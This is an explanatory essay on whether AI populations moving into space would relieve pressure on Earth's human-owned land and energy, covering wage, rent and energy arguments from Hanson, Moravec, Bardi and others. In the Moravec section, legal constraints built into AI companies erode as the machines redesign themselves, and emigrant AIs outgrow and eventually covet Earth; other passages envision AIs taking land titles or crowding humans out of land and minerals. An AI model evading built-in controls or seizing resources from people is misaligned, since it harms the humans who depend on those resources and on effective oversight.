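# Would expansion into space relieve the pressure of AI populations on Earth resources held by humans?

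## The question and the resources at stake

Anyone with a spare computer can run a second copy of an AI system that does a person's job, which makes the system economically very different from a human worker. If such systems come to do most work, their number could grow as fast as factories can build hardware and power plants can supply electricity. The AI population is the number of AI workers or minds running at once. It requires land, energy and matter, and humans already own most of the useful land and energy sites on Earth. Space has far more of these resources and few owners. Economists and futurists disagree about whether AI populations would expand into space and whether that would leave humans on Earth better off.

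Suppose humans own all of Earth's land, including every good site for a solar farm, a dam or a reactor. AI workers own nothing, so they or their operators rent what they run on, and their number doubles every year. Sunlight in space is free to anyone who puts up a panel. For the first few years, landowners do well because each new AI worker bids for their sites. Humans who own no land do badly because the same bidding drives up the price of food, housing and electricity. At some point, a panel in orbit becomes cheaper than one more site on Earth. The dispute is over whether that point comes soon enough to matter, and what happens on Earth afterward.

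### Malthus, and what copying does to wages

Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, argued in 1798 that a population able to grow faster than output will drive its own wages down to near subsistence. Malthusian pressure is this fall in income per head towards subsistence. Because land is fixed, each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before, and wages fall with that contribution. As long as a worker earns more than a family needs to survive, families grow and send more workers onto the same land, so wages keep falling until they just cover survival. A better plough raises wages for a while, but the population then grows until wages fall back to subsistence.

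*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) puts the argument into a standard formula, Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ·Wᶜ, where Y is output, L is labor, K is capital such as machines and buildings, W is land or anything else that investment cannot increase, and A is the level of technology. The exponents add up to one. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. If labor and capital both double while land and technology stay fixed, the wage falls by a factor of 2ᶜ. In this formula, c is also the share of output that goes to landowners. If that share is 5%, each doubling cuts the wage by a little over 3%, and 20 doublings halve it.

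Human populations take a very long time to double 20 times, so technology can raise output faster than population grows, as it has done. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib, calls the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans over the past few centuries. But Guive Assadi suggests in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that the modern era could be a short break between two Malthusian ones, because if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per head must eventually stop growing, and population growth could then reduce it.

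Raising children is the slow step in Malthus's loop. Even the Hutterites, a religious community that averaged nine children per family for a century, need more than a decade to double their population. In an early analysis of growth without that step, *If Uploads Come First*, the George Mason University economist Robin Hanson (1994) imagined working emulations of particular human brains run on computers. He later named them ems. A copy of a trained contract lawyer needs no childhood or law school and can start work the same day. The population can then grow as fast as factories make new hardware, provided somebody pays for it, and a copy who expects good wages could borrow the money to buy its own.

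This can happen even if most ems do not want it. If a few contract lawyers keep copying themselves as long as they think a copy's life would be worth living, the wage for contract law falls to about the lowest pay any of them will accept, and a large share of all contract lawyers are then copies of one person.

Hanson gave Gizmodo a formula for how low wages would be: the rent and running costs of the hardware, plus each copy's share of the training bill, plus a premium just large enough to bring a second capable em into the same line of work. To use invented numbers, if hardware and power cost $1 an hour, training cost $1 billion, and a million copies worked 10,000 hours each, training would add ten cents an hour. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects almost all wages to end up within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, once about a thousand scanned humans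 compete for the work.

The argument does not depend on brain emulation, since Barnett makes it for any AI that can replace a human in every task. If a firm owns the AI, its "wage" is the price the firm charges for an hour of its work. The old floor under human wages was the cost of keeping a person alive, because starving workers leave the labor force. With AI workers in the market, the floor becomes the cost of the energy an AI worker uses, which could be far less energy than a human body needs. Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of human wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity. Wages also need not start falling immediately. In the growth model in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, human wages rise at first, while computers mostly make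 people more productive, and fall later, when computers mostly take their jobs.

Cheap copies alone do not produce this result, though, and the missing ingredient is the reason space comes into it. The economist Philip Trammell, in a post on the ambiguous effect of full automation on wages, points out that adding robots is like adding people. If everything else grows in step, the result is a bigger economy and wages need not fall. They fall reliably when robots substitute perfectly for people and something that both need runs short, so that each has fewer natural resources to work with. Since natural resources now take a small share of output, Trammell thinks this force is weak at present. (Trammell also describes a second route to low wages, in which investors move capital out of tools that help people and into machines that need none. More land would do nothing about that one.)

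*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches the same condition by a different argument. In its model, a worker's wage settles at or below the value of the computing that would reproduce the work. Total wages still end up at least as high as they were before AI, because a group of workers could always separate from the AI economy and work as they did before, and an efficient market must pay them at least that much to stay. The proof assumes that only computing and human skill are scarce. If land is also finite, the separate group has to bid against the AI economy for its fields. Restrepo expects AI to ease this problem by expanding the supply of land and energy. There is a limit to how far it could do so on Earth, and much more room in space.

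### Who collects when land runs short

When land is scarce, landowners gain what workers lose. In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), Ricardo defined rent as the payment for the "original and indestructible powers of the soil", which excludes what a tenant pays for barns, drains and fences. The same idea applies to any resource in fixed supply, such as a windy ridge or a plot next to a city.

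Ricardo's example has three grades of land that yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn (a quarter is an old measure of grain) for the same labor and capital. While the population is small, people farm only the best grade, and nobody pays rent because other plots of it are free. As the population grows, some farmers have to use the second grade. A farmer is now equally well off working 90-quarter land rent-free or paying ten quarters for 100-quarter land, so the best land rents for ten. When the third grade comes into use, the rent rises to 20 on the best land and ten on the second, without the landlords doing anything.

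Crowding can raise rent even when no new land comes into use. In another of Ricardo's cases, a tenant puts £1,000 into a farm and gets 100 quarters of grain. A second £1,000 in the same farm adds 85 quarters, and a third adds 75. The total rent rises from nothing to 15 quarters after the second investment and to 35 after the third, made up of 25 on the first £1,000 and 10 on the second. Packing more computers onto a site with a limited power supply would raise its rent in the same way.

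If space offered unlimited sites that yielded 85 quarters after the user had paid for launch, repairs and slow communications, nobody would use the 80-quarter land. The second grade would rent for five quarters instead of ten, and the best for 15 instead of 20. If space yielded only 70, nothing would change until crowding on Earth had pushed the return on the last thousand pounds below 70. Space therefore caps the rent of a site on Earth at the difference between its yield and that of a site in space. Cheaper launch lowers the cap, and anything that makes Earth an especially good place to do business raises it. Ricardo allowed for this when he wrote that owners could charge for even unlimited land of uniform quality where it had "peculiar advantages of situation".

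Ricardo also saw that relief of this kind may not last. When a farming improvement makes the worst land unnecessary, rents fall. Cheap corn then leads to more investment, higher wages and more people, until the worst land comes back into use and rents return to their old level. Ricardo thought this would take a considerable period, but he was thinking of a human population, which grows only as fast as people are born and grow up.

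### What would count as relief

"Relieve the pressure" can mean different things, and an argument that works for one meaning may fail for another.

In the most literal sense, relief means lower prices for those who have to buy or rent resources. Barnett worries that AI operators can turn the materials and energy of farmland to computing, so a large enough AI population would bid up land until a human worker could not earn enough to buy food. A supply of sites in space would help that worker but not the worker's landlord. Restrepo notes that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce factors would still rise in an economy with AI, and that humans own those factors. A person who lives on rent from a solar farm in Spain, for example, would benefit if AI populations stayed on Earth and kept bidding for resources.

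Relief can also mean a weaker incentive to take resources from their owners by force, fraud or a change in the law. Landlords benefit from this kind of relief, though they lose from lower rents. In the example above, space cut the rent on the best land from 20 quarters a year to 15, so the owner loses five quarters a year and anyone who seized the land would gain five fewer. That may not make the owner safe, since seizure also depends on how difficult it would be and who would resist. Hanson argued in 1994 that revolts are rarer between groups who live and trade together than between groups who live apart, and thought it might therefore be ill-advised to banish uploads to space. If that is right, expansion into space would make Earth less worth taking but also weaken the ties that discourage taking it.

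Many people care most about the physical meaning, which is a planet with breathable air, tolerable temperatures and room for crops. This can vary independently of the other two. Human owners with secure titles could sell or lease the surface piece by piece to computing firms until little of it was fit to live on. An AI civilization that had taken all the land titles might still leave the biosphere alone, as governments do with national parks.

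### How much there is

Power is a better measure of these resources than area. Hanson estimated in 1994 that billions of uploads could live and work in one high-rise building if it had enough power and cooling. He estimated that on very advanced hardware, which nobody has built, a mind running at 260 times human speed would use about 16 watts, or about 0.06 watts at human speed. At 0.06 watts each, the power humans use today could run about 300 trillion minds at human speed.

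This kind of growth is easiest to follow in doublings. Humanity's total energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), or about 2 × 10¹³ watts on average. The galaxy's figure is based on an estimate in *Global cosmic-ray related luminosity and energy budget of the Milky Way* (2010) that its stars emit as much light as 40 billion Suns.

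| Source of power | Watts | Multiple of today's use | Doublings from today's use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human energy use in 2025 | 2 × 10¹³ | 1 | 0 |
| 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | about 60 | about 6 |
| All the sunlight Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | about 6,000 | about 13 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | about 20 trillion | about 44 |
| The Milky Way's starlight | 1.5 × 10³⁷ | about 8 × 10²³ | about 79 |

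Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. That fraction is the best single argument that AI populations would have little need of Earth. The second row is included because nearly all the energy used on Earth ends up as heat, and the planet can take only so much extra heat and stay habitable. By the third row, no sunlight is left for plants.

Errors in the inputs have little effect on the number of doublings. Published estimates of the Milky Way's light output range from 23 to 67 billion times the Sun's, and using either extreme would change the last row by less than one doubling.

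The time needed to reach each row depends on the doubling rate. World energy supply grew 1.7% in 2025, a rate that doubles it in about 41 years. At that pace humanity would need more than 500 years to use as much power as Earth absorbs from the Sun, and about 1,800 to use as much as the Sun emits. Hanson expects an economy of ems to double every few weeks. At one doubling a month, the first level would take 13 doublings, or 13 months, and the second 44 doublings, or less than four years, if anything could be built that fast. The last row is out of reach on any such schedule, because light takes tens of thousands of years to cross the galaxy.

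### Where the disagreement lies

One view is that, because Earth receives only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's energy, AI populations would move outward to use the rest and would give up very little by leaving Earth, or a large part of it, as a human preserve. In Hanson's picture of the em era, however, minds that think a thousand times faster than humans find physical transport painfully slow, so they crowd into a few dense cities on Earth and mostly ignore space. A third group accepts that AI populations would move outward but points to the doublings column, where even going from Earth's sunlight to the Sun's full output allows only 31 more doublings. Others object that abundance elsewhere has never given much protection to an owner who lacks the political power to defend what is left.

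The answer depends partly on engineering and cost. If sparing Earth costs a spacefaring economy almost nothing, a weak reason to spare it may be enough. If mines and factories in space take decades to establish while AI populations double every year, Earth will fill up before they can help. The places where companies are building their computers now give a little evidence about this timing. The answer also depends on how rising rents would affect the humans who own land, and on whether open frontiers in the past raised wages or lowered rents for the people who stayed at home.

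## The case that AI populations would move outward and leave Earth to humans

Writers who expect AI populations to leave Earth to humans mostly agree that space has far more of what machines need. They differ on what would stop the machines from using Earth as well. Some rely on law, others on economics or on the machines' own preferences.

### Moravec's taxed reserve

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, developed a detailed version of this view in the 1990s, first in essays and then in the book *Robot* (1999). In *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993), automated companies do almost all the work by about 2050. Because only people can vote, they tax the companies to pay everyone a pension from birth.

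In Moravec's scenario, companies expand into space because voters heavily tax large and dangerous facilities on Earth, and because the companies need enormous research projects. Ordinary goods have become too cheap to earn much, so only new inventions bring in enough money from human customers to pay the taxes. A company can send an asteroid a small "seed" colony of robots, which builds everything else using local rock and sunlight. The colony then radios product designs to the parent company and receives market feedback in return.

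A human tax inspector couldn't control a superintelligent company, so Moravec would build the law into the companies themselves. One part of each company would make plans, and a simpler part would decide which outcomes the company prefers. Humans would write corporate law into the simpler part so that the company has no desire to cheat. "Police" clauses would make law-abiding companies act together against any company that broke the law, either by refusing to deal with it or by using force. Moravec suggests extending these clauses to defend Earth against threats from the rest of the solar system.

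Under Moravec's regulations, a machine can stay on Earth if it pays taxes, finds human customers and does without a vote. He thinks engineers could build it to enjoy this arrangement. Humans who want to become machines must give up their pension, their vote, police protection and the right to live on Earth, in return for enough money to set up a homestead in space. Moravec calls these emigrants Exes, and uses the same word for space divisions whose parent companies have gone out of business. In *We, robots?*, a Globe and Mail review of *Robot*, Dewdney (1999) concluded that all of Moravec's regulations were ways to get superintelligences off the planet.

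The Exes are the weak point of the plan. They are far from humans and pay no tax, and the laws built into the former company divisions fade as the divisions redesign themselves. They also trade with one another, so they don't need human customers. Moravec expects them to grow faster than Earth's "tame" economy, so the companies defending Earth fall further behind every year. As an invented example, if the two economies start out equal, and the tame one doubles every two years while the Exes' doubles every year, the Exes' economy is about a thousand times larger after 20 years.

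In *Superhumanism* (Platt, 1995), an interview for Wired, Moravec agreed that the system "is unstable". He expected Earth to be only a temporary reserve for humans, because the machines in space would use up the materials and sunlight around them and eventually want Earth too. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said. *Re: Disquieting transhumanism* (Fehlinger, 2001) quotes the same prediction from his book *Robot*: "The genteel earthling lifestyle cannot last forever." Moravec minded less than most people would, because he thought of the machines as humanity's children and expected them to re-create people in simulations.

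The separation between AIs in space and humans on Earth might not even be peaceful while it lasted. *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997) contrasts Moravec with the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who expected the humans controlling Earth to chase the machines' builders into space and try to destroy them. The builders would then have to develop weapons as quickly as they could.

### Bardi's treeline

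*The Limits to AIs* (2026), an essay Ugo Bardi wrote with the AI model Claude, presents a version of the case that requires no enforcement. Bardi starts from a 1934 experiment in which the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of the single-celled organism *Paramecium* in one flask with one food supply, and one species died out. The experiment illustrates competitive exclusion, the principle that two species cannot live indefinitely on the same limiting resource. Humans need sunlit land for crops, and AIs need it for solar panels. Bardi thinks AIs would win a direct contest for that land and that humans "risk being paneled out".

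Bardi expects AIs and humans to divide territory much as trees and grass do on a mountain. Trees usually beat grass by shading it, but above a certain altitude the cold stops them from moving nutrients efficiently between roots and leaves, and grass grows without competition from them. Solar panels do best in deserts, where few people live. Cloud cuts their output by 40 to 60 percent in tropical wet forests, and low sun and snow hinder them north of about 60 degrees. Bardi estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the world's ice-free land is bad for panels but decent for people. Panels and chips also use scarce minerals, so AIs would put them where each one produces the most, which means deserts and, above all, space. Most AIs would end up on satellites, with perhaps some land near the equator, and humans would keep the temperate and polar regions.

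The comparison with trees is weaker than it looks. Trees cannot grow above the treeline, but Bardi admits that AIs could cover cloudy land with solar panels and get less power from them. Where AIs would stop building panels therefore depends on prices, and cheaper panels would move that limit into the forests.

Bardi's example of peaceful separation has a similar problem. Bardi says chimpanzees and bonobos survive because people have no interest in living in trees in a hot, wet forest. But people want the land and timber, and they hunt the animals. Both species are now endangered.

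### What space offers a machine

Much of the physical case for moving outward comes from a plan for human settlement in space. In *The Colonization of Space* (1974), the Princeton physicist O'Neill argued that nearly all industry could leave Earth's biosphere in less than a century. People would live inside rotating cylinders about four miles across and 16 miles long, which together would have room for at least 20,000 times the world population at the time. The New York Times reported that this would leave Earth as "a worldwide park" with few permanent residents, according to *Securing Adjustable Climate*, an essay in the Avery Review.

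O'Neill gave 1988 as the earliest possible date for a first space colony, and nobody has built one. But his cylinders needed air, soil, farms and a spinning steel structure weighing 7.5 tons per square meter to keep people alive and comfortable, and machines could do without most of that.

**Sunlight** is the clearest advantage of space. Bardi compares the 1,360 watts that reach each square meter in space at Earth's distance from the Sun, day and night, with an average of about 200 watts at the best sites on the ground, a ratio of about seven. Bardi puts the effective ratio at ten to fifteen but does not show how. Any given panel is therefore better placed in space than on Earth, before counting the cost of getting it there. The Sun's total output, which is far greater than the sunlight reaching Earth, is a reason to leave only for a population big enough to need it, not for a single machine.

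**Space has no weather or biosphere.** Moravec points out that vacuum is good for electronics and optics, though deadly to living things. A company can also run dangerous experiments there with no neighbors nearby. But Bardi notes that radiation damages circuits, so machines need shielding and spare parts. For ordinary computing, space looks at best about as usable as Earth, but it is better for huge or hazardous projects. Some of that advantage comes from human laws and would shrink if voters on Earth relaxed them.

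A single computer is easier to cool on Earth, where air and water carry heat away, than in space, where it can only radiate heat. A square meter of radiator at room temperature sheds about 460 watts from each side. But a population using a large share of the Sun's output would have to live in space, because that much waste heat would make Earth uninhabitable.

**Shallow gravity wells.** In mid-1970s testimony reproduced by the National Space Society, O'Neill said that launching material into free space takes a twentieth as much energy from the Moon as from Earth. An electric launcher several miles long could throw lunar soil into space without rockets. This makes building in space much cheaper, but it does not make space a better place to build than Earth, because a factory on Earth that supplies customers on Earth has nothing to launch.

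Asteroids are a more complicated case. Bardi writes that their gravity is almost no obstacle, but O'Neill testified that bringing asteroid material to his colony site would take about as much energy as bringing it from Earth. Both can be right, because leaving an asteroid takes almost no energy, but moving the cargo into a different orbit around the Sun takes a lot. An asteroid is therefore a good place for machines that will stay there, like Moravec's seed colonies, but a less convenient source of material for a factory near Earth.

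**Raw materials.** Lunar soil from the Apollo 11 site was 40% oxygen, 19% silicon, 14% iron and 6% aluminum by weight. It contained very little carbon, nitrogen or hydrogen, which O'Neill expected to get from carbon-rich asteroids. He calculated that a few large asteroids held enough material for colonies with more than ten thousand times Earth's land area. Space has far more material than Earth, but Earth's metals are often easier to extract because geological processes have concentrated them into ores. Bardi expects copper, for example, to be rare everywhere else, though machines with enough energy could still extract it. Space could therefore supply many materials, but Earth is the better source until its ores run low.

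The last advantage, cold, lies much farther out. In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, Ćirković and Bradbury start from a physical limit on computing. The most information, in bits, that a computer can process with energy E at temperature T is E/(kT ln 2), where k is Boltzmann's constant. Halving the temperature therefore doubles the maximum computing per unit of energy. They conclude that advanced machine civilizations would move toward the cold rim of the galaxy until matter became too scarce. They also mention earlier suggestions that our descendants might prefer the outer solar system.

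The minimum energy needed to erase a bit, known as Landauer's limit, falls with temperature. This doesn't help a computer near Earth, because an object in full sunlight there settles at about 280 kelvin, the temperature of a cool day. Near Neptune it would settle at about 50 kelvin, where the limit would allow nearly six times as much computing per unit of energy as at room temperature. But sunlight there is 900 times weaker, and a radiator that cold would need more than a thousand times the area to shed the same heat as one at room temperature. Today's chips also use thousands of times more energy than the limit. Cold therefore makes space better than Earth only for extremely efficient machines that can run slowly.

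### Why more room in space does not empty Earth

Even if space has all these advantages, AI populations could still want Earth. In the farming example based on Ricardo, tenants left only the worst land for space and kept paying rent on the rest. Space would have to be better than the best sites on Earth, after all costs, before anyone had a reason to abandon those sites. Even then, a fast-growing population would use both if factories in space could not be built fast enough to support it.

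According to TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber told a United Nations summit that AIs will realize most resources lie outside "our thin film of biosphere". Most resources do lie outside it, but that alone does not give AIs a reason to spare the biosphere if they can use resources in both places.

Moravec's extra premise is a law strong enough to keep wild machines away from Earth. *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* (Blair) suggests why Earth would badly need that law. Moravec explains that as settlement spread outward, machines near Earth would be surrounded by other machines. With no room to expand, they would have to make better use of the matter they already had, and any inert matter would be more valuable as a computer. Earth would be a large mass of such matter in the middle of their territory.

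Bardi also assumes that minerals are scarce enough for AIs to save their solar panels for the sunniest places. That scarcity might keep solar farms out of Finland, but it would also give AIs a reason to mine there. Bardi accepts this and expects AIs to mine whatever minerals humans have left. People would then live by recycling the ruins of industrial civilization, perhaps as farmers and in smaller numbers. This arrangement would leave humans much of the land surface but very little of the mineral wealth beneath it.

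Bardi does offer AIs a reason to look after the biosphere, since living cells may make some organic compounds better than any factory in space. The essay ends with the hope that superior minds will be merciful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, replies that the rich do not give things away just because they can spare them.

Ćirković and Bradbury assume that advanced civilizations care more about efficient computing than about territory, and they call this their most controversial assumption. They picture such a civilization as a compact city-state with little interest in building an empire. It might leave younger civilizations alone in case they discovered a computer design it had missed. If AI populations were like this, Earth would probably be safe, but the Malthusian problem would never have arisen, because it depends on a population that keeps growing.

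O'Neill assumed that people would move willingly because life in the cylinders would be pleasant, and that there would always be enough cylinders. The second assumption was reasonable for humans, because the world's population was doubling every 35 years and he expected the colonies to double every six, so housing could grow much faster than the population. At that rate of population growth, people would take about 500 years to fill space for 20,000 times their number. An AI population that doubled every year would need the same increase in room in less than 15 years, and colonies that doubled every six years could not supply it.

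## The case that a machine economy would stay concentrated on Earth

Hanson expects ems to gain so much from living close together that they would mostly ignore space. In his scenario, most of them crowd into a few hot, dense cities, where physical transport seems so slow to them that it is "hugely discouraging space travel". Space has far more sunlight than Earth, but a worker who moved there would be farther from colleagues, customers and suppliers. Whether ems would stay on Earth depends on how much they would lose from that distance.

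### How far apart fast minds can be

A person takes about a tenth of a second to react, so a conversation feels immediate if replies arrive sooner than that. A kilo-em, which thinks 1,000 times faster than a human, reacts in a tenth of a millisecond. Light travels 30 km in that time. Because the signal must make a round trip, two kilo-ems must be within 15 km of each other to talk without noticing a delay. In optical fiber, where light travels about a third slower, the limit is 10 km.

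In general, the limit is ct/(2s), where c is the speed of light, t is the human reaction time and s is how many times faster than a human the mind runs. In a talk on his book, Hanson calculates a limit of about 1,000 km for ems 16 times faster than humans. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* argues that digital minds could think 10,000 times faster than people even on 2025 hardware, which would reduce the limit to 1.5 km.

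The table shows how long an answer takes to arrive from various places, first in clock time and then as a fast mind would experience it.

| Where the answer comes from | Round trip at light speed | For a mind 1,000 times faster | For a mind 10,000 times faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 km away | 0.1 milliseconds | 0.1 seconds | 1 second |
| Low orbit, 550 km overhead | 3.7 milliseconds | 3.7 seconds | 37 seconds |
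| The opposite side of Earth | 0.13 seconds | 2.2 minutes | 22 minutes |
| The Moon | 2.6 seconds | 43 minutes | 7 hours |
| Mars | 6 to 45 minutes | 4 days to a month | 6 weeks to 10 months |

Low orbit is closer than most of Earth. A kilo-em in London would get an answer sooner from a satellite 550 km overhead than from an office in Rome, about 1,400 km away. The satellite circles the planet about every hour and a half, so its signals need relays when it is not overhead. Even so, delay is a weak reason to avoid low orbit. It is a much better reason to avoid the Moon, where a kilo-em could exchange letters with people on Earth but not hold a meeting with them.

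Moving objects is slower still. For a kilo-em, a 15-minute truck trip across a 15 km city feels like ten days, a three-day flight to the Moon feels like eight years, and a one-year flight to Mars feels like a thousand years.

An em would not have to experience the whole journey, though. Hanson thinks the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so a passenger could avoid nearly all of that cost by slowing down or pausing. Once there was a computer at the destination, the em could also stay at home and send a copy by radio. A LessWrong post, *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*, argues that fast minds would turn inward because each gain in speed makes the distances outside seem longer. One commenter replied that a mind bored by watching a bullet cross the room could sleep for a few milliseconds. Others pointed out that if even one AI wanted to expand, the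 others' preference for staying would not prevent it. Hanson's model of interstellar settlement is about colonists who want to expand.

The interest rate is a harder obstacle to overcome than boredom because it affects a slow em or a perfectly patient AI as much as a fast one. If the economy doubles every month, money invested at home doubles 12 times during a one-year trip to Mars, which multiplies it by 4,096. To break even, a mine on Mars would have to be worth more than 4,000 times its cost when the ship arrived. But this depends heavily on the growth rate. If the economy doubled once a year, the mine would only need to be worth twice its cost. The argument is also weak against expansion into low orbit, which a rocket reaches in about ten minutes.

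Hanson applies the argument only to the em era, which he thinks might last just a year or two, and he does not try to predict what follows. He is therefore claiming that space settlement would come late as ems experience time, though it might not be late by the calendar.

### Whether 15 km is really a limit

Keith Henson, a veteran of the space settlement movement, takes the argument about delay much further than Hanson does. In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, he imagines uploaded people running a million times faster than humans. If they tolerate a delay of at most two subjective seconds, they must live within 300 meters of each other. Henson puts about 28 million of them in a sphere that size, deep in the ocean for cooling, and concludes that a civilization whose members can talk to each other would be much smaller than Earth.

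Some of his figures for longer distances are too high. He gives the subjective delay to the Moon as two months, when it should be one, and the delay to the far side of Earth's orbit as 2,169 years, when it should be about 63. The 300-meter figure is right and follows from the speed he assumes.

In *Henson On Ems*, Hanson rejects both the assumption that ems would run a million times faster than humans and the idea that conversation determines the size of a community. Running a million times faster should cost a million times more, he argues, which workers on low wages could not afford. He adds that people had integrated cultures when messages took weeks to arrive, and that city size has depended more on how far people could commute in an hour than on how far they could talk. By the same reasoning, his own figure of 15 km is the range of easy conversation between kilo-ems, and their economy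 could extend well beyond it.

*Variations*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, also suggests that typical em speeds might slowly fall during the em era, because cities would grow and signals would take longer to cross them. An em running at half the speed could talk easily over twice the distance, and a city with twice the radius has four times the area. Slowing down would therefore let a growing population expand on Earth before it turned to space, but it would also make space more accessible. For an em running at a thousandth of human speed, an answer from Mars takes less than three subjective seconds even when the planet is at its farthest. Hanson expects retired ems to run slowly because it is cheap, so they might mind living in space the least.

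### What ems would gain from a city

People and firms are more productive when they are close to many others, and economists call these gains agglomeration economies. A specialist in a large city can find enough customers, a factory can get a spare part the same day, and people learn from competitors they meet. Traffic eventually cancels out the gains in human cities, but ems could avoid most of it. In *Em City By Combo Auction*, Hanson describes city centers full of computers, where ems doing office work meet by exchanging signals without moving their brains. Ems with small physical bodies do manual work farther out. Without commuters, a city could grow far larger before crowding made it less productive.

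The physicist Luís Bettencourt and colleagues proposed that a city's output Y grows with its population N as Y = Y₀Nᵇ, where Y₀ is a constant and b is the scaling exponent. If b is one, large and small cities produce the same amount per person. *Superlinear Scaling for Innovation in Cities* (2008) lists an exponent of 1.15 for GDP and attributes it to the networks of contacts that city dwellers form. *Urban Scaling and Effects of Municipal Boundaries* (2022) gives about the same figure for the Netherlands. At 1.15, a city with twice the population produces 2.22 times as much, or 11% more per person.

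Later work has made this rule look much less universal. *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (2013) used commuting and population density to draw the boundaries of cities in England and Wales in thousands of ways. Most of the indicators it tested grew in proportion to population, wherever the boundaries were drawn. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) finds exponents above one for incomes in Australian cities and GDP in Brazilian ones, but German GDP is consistent with an exponent of exactly one. A review, *Urban Scaling Laws* (2024), adds that the result can depend on the statistical method and the choice of boundary. In some cases, changing the boundary moves an indicator's exponent from above one to below it, or the reverse.

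Whether the exponent is 1 or 1.15 matters a lot for ems because their cities could be so large. Hanson's extrapolation from past eras suggests communities of about a trillion. With an exponent of 1.15, a trillion ems in one city would each produce 2.8 times as much as they would if they were split among 1,000 separate cities. Each em in an orbital colony of a million would produce only about an eighth as much as one in the trillion-em city. Competition keeps em wages close to the cost of hardware and power, so the colony could survive only if its costs per em were also about an eighth as high. If the exponent were 1, the colony would not have this disadvantage.

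A trillion is also tens of thousands of times the population of any human city, and nobody knows whether the rule would hold at that scale. There are reasons to think it would be weaker for ems. Big human cities may owe some of their advantage to talented people moving there, but ems would mostly be copies of the same few hundred people wherever they lived. A small em city could also download a rare specialist. It would still lack a big city's spare parts and chance meetings, which may matter a good deal, but we can't reliably estimate their value from the human evidence.

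### Antarctica first

Ems who wanted more room could expand into places closer than space. Econlib (2008) quotes Hanson's prediction from the same year that "we'll colonize Antarctica and the Earth oceans long before" space, because they are much less harsh and have plenty of the sunlight and materials that space offers. He was arguing about human settlers and the American space budget. Machines need no air, so a harsh environment would matter less to them, and Antarctica's long dark winter makes it a poor site for solar panels. But the oceans offer cooling and the deserts offer sunlight, and repair crews can reach either without a rocket.

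*Solar system colonisation might not be driven by economics* makes a related argument. Asteroids contain vast amounts of metal, but a small supply nearby is more useful than a vast one far away until someone pays for the infrastructure to reach it, and a small economy never will. A commenter adds that mining in space would be profitable only if robots could do it very cheaply, and that robots so cheap could also mine lower-grade ores on Earth. Space's only remaining advantage would then be the quantity of material it holds, which is useful to an economy that has already grown very large.

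The Space Review's *Colonizing Antarctica and other anti-space fables* gives five replies to people who say we should settle Antarctica before space. It says that Antarctica is a dead end and that a colony there would share most of the catastrophes that might strike the rest of Earth. It also argues that civilizations benefit from difficult projects, that the Antarctic Treaty rules out commercial use of the continent's resources, and that settlers would disturb the penguins. Most of these replies concern humanity's survival and character, and they give an em looking for a cheap place to run little reason to choose the Moon.

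The point about law is more relevant. The Space Review contrasts Antarctica with Alaska, which is also cold and remote. No treaty closed Alaska to development, and its GDP per person is now higher than that of the United States as a whole. If governments protected the empty parts of Earth as they have protected Antarctica, AI operators might go to space sooner than construction costs alone would suggest. One commenter on the essay about the solar system predicts that mining companies would likewise leave Earth once launching a rocket became cheaper than years of paperwork and payments to local residents.

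Earth's empty places might also fill up quickly. Energy use would need only about 13 doublings from today's level to equal all the sunlight Earth absorbs, and another commenter expects growth to speed up enough to reach that limit this century. If the economy doubled every month and energy use kept pace with output, reaching the limit would take about a year.

Energy use might not grow as fast as output, because Hanson expects the energy needed for each computing operation to fall throughout the em era. But output that doubles monthly for a year or two doubles 12 to 24 times. Unless efficiency gains accounted for a large share of those doublings, ems would run short of room on Earth before the era ended, and the case for ignoring space would no longer hold.

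### Work that can be done far away

How strongly an economy stays concentrated in one place also depends on how often its workers need to talk. Financial trading is an extreme case. Henson quotes a talk by the technologist Kevin Slavin about trading firms that hollowed out buildings in Lower Manhattan to be near the point where internet cables enter the city. Because light travels only 300 meters in a microsecond, a firm farther away would get its information a few microseconds late.

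Much other work requires communication only at the start, to receive a question, and at the end, to return the answer. A kilo-em that spends a subjective week checking the design of a turbine takes about ten minutes by the clock. If the em works on the Moon, the answer arrives 2.6 seconds later than it would from next door, a delay of less than half a percent. Simulations, searches for mathematical proofs and film rendering are similar.

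Hanson's own account of em work is less favorable to the Moon. He expects short-lived copies to do most of it, often in tasks that take one subjective hour. For a kilo-em, that hour lasts 3.6 seconds of real time, so sending the task to the Moon and back would add 43 subjective minutes. The lunar computer could work on other tasks while the messages traveled, but anyone who needed one answer before asking the next question would wait about 70% longer. Doing the same task in low orbit would delay the answer by only 0.1%.

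The training of a single AI model can be split among distant data centers, even though it uses thousands of chips that normally combine their results after every step. Google reported in 2025 that it had trained its Gemini 2.5 models across several data centers while keeping all the chips synchronized. In November 2025, Microsoft connected a new data center in Atlanta to one in Wisconsin, roughly 1,000 km away, to work on the same training jobs. A signal makes that round trip through fiber in around ten milliseconds, while a training step on a very large model can take several seconds, so the delay adds little time if the cables can carry enough data.

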